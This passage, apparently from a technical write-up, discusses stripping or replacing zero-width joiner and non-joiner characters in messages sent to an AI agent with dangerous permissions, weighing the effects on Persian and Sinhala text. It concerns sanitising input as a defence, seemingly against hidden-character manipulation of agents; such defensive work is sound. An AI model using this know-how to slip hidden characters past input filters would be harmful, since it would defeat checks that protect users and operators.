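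For an agent with dangerous permissions, a reasonable compromise is to remove all joiners from messages in languages that do not need them and apply the context rules to the rest. If an operator insists on removing them from Persian too, replacing each non-joiner between Persian letters with a space would do less harm than deleting it. Many Persian writers already use a space there, and it would keep "a letter" from turning into "names of". This would not suit Sinhala, where SentencePiece caused the errors by replacing the joiner with a space.
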